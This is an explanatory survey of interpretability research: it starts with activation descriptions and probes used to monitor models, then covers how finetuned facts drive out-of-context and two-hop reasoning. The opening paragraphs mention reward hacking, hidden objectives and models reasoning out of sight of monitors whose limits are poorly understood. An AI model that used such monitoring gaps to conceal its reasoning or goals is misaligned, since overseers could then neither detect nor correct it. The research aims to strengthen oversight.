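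The same checks also found a case in which the model's internal record was wrong and its answer was consistent with that record. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers used them to find faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with replies in other languages. Because the answer matched the model's mistaken inference about the user, a monitor looking for conflicts between record and answer would have found none.

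The descriptions can be false even when the tool reconstructs activations well from them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting the training from false descriptions. The resulting tool explained 68% of the variance in activations, compared with 70% for one trained normally, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 does much better, but while 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, only 24% were for details, which would include who lives in which country. Propositional probes cover far less, but they return statements that a researcher can mark right or wrong one by one.

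AI companies already use simpler probes to monitor their models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, automated investigations and human staff. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Such probes are built to detect one kind of behaviour and do not reconstruct the model's internal record of a text.

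Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for these tools is growing because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted its focus from explaining models completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

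Steinhardt (2026) has since proposed a broader approach in *Foundation Models for Oversight*. He plans to train a model on many experiments on another model, so that it can answer questions such as whether that other model has an objective it would not disclose. The overseeing model would have to turn each question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it, so that people have grounds to trust the answer.

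## How can a model answer questions that follow from a fact it was finetuned on?

Binding concerns facts in a model's context, which the model holds in its activations, whereas finetuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" stores a fact in the weights. The finetuned model can repeat this fact and can also answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, even though the finetuning data did not state this and the prompt does not mention Tokyo.

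Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 after finetuning a model on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description was of a chatbot named Pangolin that speaks German, and the model replied in German when the researchers prompted it as Pangolin. In a later experiment, models finetuned only to pick the riskier of two options then described themselves as risky.

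Feng and colleagues compare the process to sending a message. Finetuning encodes the fact in the weights without information about later questions, and the model must decode it when asked a question. They wanted to know which components encode and decode the fact, and how these components came to work together.

### Three roles

They divide the work among three groups of components, which together make up the extractive structures:

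- Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo as changes to their weights.
- Upstream components process the question and pass on "John Doe" in a form that triggers the stored link.
- Downstream components take the result, Tokyo, and turn it into "Japanese".

Finetuning changes every component a little, but only the changes in the informative ones should matter. The model already had the other two groups.

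A separate causal intervention identifies each role. All three measure a reward *R*, the log probability of the first token of the right answer. For a component C with original weights *W*<sub>C</sub> and finetuned weights *W*′<sub>C</sub>, the informative score is

*I*<sub>C</sub> = *R*[*W*<sub>C</sub> ← *W*′<sub>C</sub>] − *R*,

the gain in reward when C alone receives its finetuned weights and everything else in the model stays as it was.

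To compute the downstream score, the researchers keep C's original weights but give it the input it would get in the finetuned model. They then insert its output into the original model and measure the gain. A component that converts cities into languages should score well, because its input now contains Tokyo.

Replacing C's output with its average over many questions removes what C contributes to the current question, and the fall in reward shows how much that contribution mattered. Feng and colleagues measure this fall once with the original weights in all later layers and once with the finetuned weights there. The upstream score is the difference between the two falls. A component that passes on "John Doe" matters more once the later layers contain a fact about him.

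Running these interventions on every component would take too long, so the authors estimate the scores from gradients.

### First and second hops

Each test question requires two facts, one new and one that the model already knew. The new fact can come first or second in the chain:

| | New fact | Known fact | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hop | John Doe lives in Tokyo | People in Tokyo speak Japanese | What do people in John Doe's city speak? |
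| Second-hop | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | Senso-ji temple is in Tokyo | Who is the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple? |

Tokyo connects the two facts but does not appear in the question. Each dataset randomly pairs 20 invented people with 20 cities.

The scores suggest that OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, looks up the two facts one after the other. For first-hop questions, MLPs in the early and middle layers store the new fact at the tokens of the person's name, and the downstream components are in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For second-hop questions, the upstream components are early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name, and late MLPs at the last token store the new fact. Some late attention heads also store facts, although earlier research had mostly attributed fact storage to MLPs.

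If this is right, preventing some layers from changing during finetuning should stop the model from drawing one kind of implication but not the other. Feng and colleagues froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8. They then ranked the 20 possible answers by probability and took the mean rank of the correct one, where 0 is best and guessing gives about 9.5.

| Frozen layers | First-hop facts | First-hop implications | Second-hop facts | Second-hop implications |
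|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All 32 (no finetuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly in either half of its layers, but the half determined which related questions it could answer. To answer a question about the language spoken in John Doe's city, the model must retrieve the city, Tokyo, before its late layers retrieve the language. If only the late layers store the city, the model retrieves Tokyo too late to use it.

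In a variant of the experiment, the authors finetuned all layers and then reset some to their original weights. Resetting the first 24 layers raised the mean rank of the first-hop facts themselves to 5.10, while resetting the last 8 left it at 0.00. So ordinary finetuning stores much of a fact like this in the earlier layers, even though the late layers can learn it on their own.

This matters for knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model without retraining it. Early methods assumed that a fact is stored in a specific place, and later work objected that an edit succeeds almost anywhere. The freezing experiment supports this objection when the model only has to repeat the fact, but shows that location affects what else the model can infer. Feng and colleagues conclude that editing methods should change a fact throughout the model. Their results complicate this advice, since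 second-hop implications improved from 1.80 to 0.50 when the first 24 layers were frozen, perhaps because the late layers then had to learn the fact more thoroughly.

Nief, Reber and colleagues found the same two sites with a different method in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025; ICLR 2026). They finetuned four models on facts about which actors star together in invented films, then ran each original model with finetuned weights swapped in only at chosen tokens. With finetuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token, the model named the co-star nearly as well as the fully finetuned one. With finetuned weights everywhere except those two places, it almost never named the co-star.

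Nief and colleagues call the process at the name "enrichment" and the one at the last token "recall", and in some cases either alone was enough. In Gemma and Llama 3, recall depended mainly on the late MLPs and the attention heads' output matrices. The rest of the attention weights could come from a model trained on similar sentences without the fact in question. This fits Feng's finding that late attention heads store facts as well as move them. But Nief and colleagues tested only how models store and retrieve the facts themselves, not how they answer questions that follow from them.

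### How a model learns to use its facts

Ordinary training does not explicitly require a model to store facts in a form that other components can use. Feng and colleagues propose that the fit between stored facts and the components that use them develops during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Suppose the model has already learned where someone lives and is then trained on a sentence about the language spoken there. It could memorize the sentence separately, or it could learn to predict it from the fact already in its weights, which would create components for extracting such facts. In the earlier draft, they point out that under this hypothesis the model could store facts in any format, because the extracting components would adapt to it later.

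So the order of the training data should matter. If every implication comes before the fact behind it, the model has nothing to extract and can only memorize the implication.

To test this, Feng and colleagues invented a rule that no model could already know. They assigned an animal to each city and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on "dax" facts and "wug" implications about 80 people, showing it each sentence eight times, with the facts first, the implications first, or everything shuffled together. They then finetuned it on "dax" facts about 20 new people and tested it on the corresponding "wug" implications.

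The model learned its training sentences in all three orders. It did much better on the new people when the facts came first or everything was shuffled than when the implications came first. It still generalized a little with the implications first, which the hypothesis does not explain. The authors suspect another mechanism but have not identified it.

The second test tries to move the extracting components from one model to another. With the facts first, the model should learn the facts in the first half of training and the extraction in the second, so the change in weights over the second half should contain the extraction. Feng and colleagues trained another copy of OLMo on counterfactual facts, in which the same 80 people had different cities, and added that change:

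*W*<sub>graft</sub> = *W*<sub>F′</sub> + (*W*<sub>F, Impl F</sub> − *W*<sub>F</sub>)

*F* is the original set of facts, *F*′ the counterfactual set and Impl *F* the implications of the original facts. If John Doe moves from Tokyo in *F* to Paris in *F*′, the grafted model should pair him with the animal that belongs to Paris, though no training sentence did. As a control, the authors grafted the change from a model trained on the original implications without the facts.

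| Model | Counterfactual implications | Original implications |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The control graft mostly transferred memorized answers. The real graft transferred something that works on facts it was never trained with, which is the best evidence for the hypothesis. It also transferred some memorized answers, as the fall from 8.55 to 3.30 for the original implications shows.

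Other results are weaker. Feng and his coauthors checked whether the components the graft changes most also have high downstream scores. The two measures were correlated, but one accounted for only 10% of the variation in the other among MLPs and 7% among attention heads. Results also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At some rates, the model learned the facts fully but still did poorly on their implications.

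Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 showed the same pattern less clearly. Averaged over five runs at the best setting for each model, the graft brought the mean rank of counterfactual implications down to 1.5 in OLMo, 3.7 in Llama 3, 4.6 in Qwen 2 and 5.2 in Gemma 2. In the last three models, the original implications ranked higher than the counterfactual ones at these settings, so the graft carried over more memorization than extraction. All these tests imitate pretraining with a small amount of extra training on an existing model, and nobody has yet observed extractive structures forming during pretraining itself.

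The form in which a model holds its existing knowledge also matters. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) also attached random animals to existing knowledge, for example a crab to everything in Europe. They finetuned models on pairs such as "Paris → crab" without mentioning continents, then asked about Munich. Across 70 such relations, the models generalized best where a linear probe could recover the original answer, such as the continent, from the activations before finetuning, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. Whether a model could state the original fact was a much weaker predictor. A model may therefore know that people in Tokyo speak Japanese but hold that knowledge in a form that it can't use to generalize from new facts.

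### False implications

A mechanism that learns "people in this city have this animal" will learn any regular association, sensible or not. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models. They finetuned each on facts about invented people and gave the implications for only a fifth of them. Some implications were true of the world, such as the language spoken in a city, while others were arbitrary, such as the programming language everyone in a country uses.

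For true pairs of city and language, the right answer had a mean rank between 0.00 and 0.13 among ten options, where 0 is the top rank. When the researchers paired each city with the wrong language, the mean rank ranged from 0.19 in Gemma 2 to 4.55 in Qwen 2. Five of the ten options were languages, so guessing among those would give a mean rank of 2. Gemma 2 clearly learned the false rule, while Qwen 2 did not. Across all the arbitrary associations, most results were better than such guessing, and as few as four examples per association could be enough.

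Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations. That seems harsh, since the rule had no exceptions in the training data, and the same behaviour counts as success in Feng's experiment with animals. But these inferences do mean that finetuning on a few true facts can teach a model a false generalization if the facts happen to share a pattern.

They also explain mathematically why so few examples suffice, using a model with a single attention layer. One matrix determines what the attention head reads from a token, and another determines what it writes. When training adjusts the two separately, it favours solutions in which their product has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Such solutions reuse the same few directions, so the model also assigns the same language to people who share a city. A model that merges the two matrices into one fits the same training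 data but does not generalize. The theory covers facts and implications trained together, so it does not explain Feng's order effect.

### Where the inference fails

A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" usually can't say who Mary Stone's husband is, a failure known as the reversal curse. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that the model represents Mary Stone one way in its lower layers, when it reads her name, and another way in its upper layers, when it is about to produce the name, so learning one representation doesn't update the other. When they trained small models in which a single learned vector stood for each person in place of a name, the models learned to reverse facts well.

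The reversal curse is hard to reconcile with Feng's account of how these components originate. Wang and Sun note that web text contains more than enough reversed facts for a model to learn the reversal rule. If training on the implications of known facts were sufficient, pretraining should have produced components for reversal too.

Combining two new facts is also hard. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (originally titled *The Two-Hop Curse*), Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) finetuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled each fact, and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the intermediate step. Without that step they did no better than chance, even though the training data included 450 worked examples of combining facts this way.

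In one experiment, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in layers 0 to 12 and the second in layers 12 to 24. The model still failed, so this order was not sufficient, although Feng's freezing results show that it is necessary.

The revised paper also reports a success, using a design modelled on Feng's. When the second fact was one the model knew from pretraining, such as who created a programming language, accuracy without written steps rose to about 20%. The model knew the second fact on its own about 65% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable to Feng's mean rank of 0.00, because a rank of 0 means only that "Japanese" was more probable than 19 other languages, whereas Balesni and colleagues required the model to produce the answer. They also tested 17 kinds of fact, while Feng's main experiments used only cities.

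In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on made-up symbols to find out why it helps if one fact is old. The models saw every fact on its own, but only some facts in combination. They could handle a new combination if its second fact had been the second step of a combination seen in training, and otherwise they always failed. When a model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers produce the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers don't learn to look up that fact from a bridge that the model has worked out internally.

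This supports Feng's idea that models learn to use facts by training on their implications, but suggests that the skill may not extend to new second facts. OLMo did better, with a mean rank of 1.80 on second-hop questions. Its bridge entities were famous cities, which must have appeared in many such combinations of facts during pretraining, whereas Hay was as new to the models as Russ.

Zhang and colleagues overcame the failure by running the same layers twice, so that the second pass could look up facts with the components that had learned them. This remedy may be fragile. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a similar looped model on questions whose bridge appeared in no combined example, and it answered almost none of them. Two versions of their own design, which feeds the bridge into the second pass as if it were an input word, answered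 nearly all of them when trained only on the answers. When they trained the design to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined.

Larger models are getting better at combining facts they know from pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without writing any reasoning steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions that required two facts and 34% of those that required three, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These scores do not show how well such models would use a fact added by finetuning.

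Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, examined that problem in knowledge editing. Shi finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to say that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The model answered 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 54% for the same questions with the original facts. At the words that refer to the country, the model's activation was usually still closer to the old country's than to Japan's. Replacing it with the activation the model has when it reads "Japan" roughly doubled accuracy, so the second step, from the country to its head of state, worked but received the wrong input.

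Shi's finetuning could change both the attention heads and the MLPs, so Feng's advice to edit a fact at every point is not enough to make it usable. How the model stores the fact also matters. Shi added a term to the training objective that pulls the activation for that person's "country of citizenship" towards the model's activation for Japan. Accuracy rose to 71%, higher than for facts learned in pretraining. The method also helped on Balesni and colleagues' invented people, who had no earlier facts to overwrite, so interference from an old fact can't be the whole problem.
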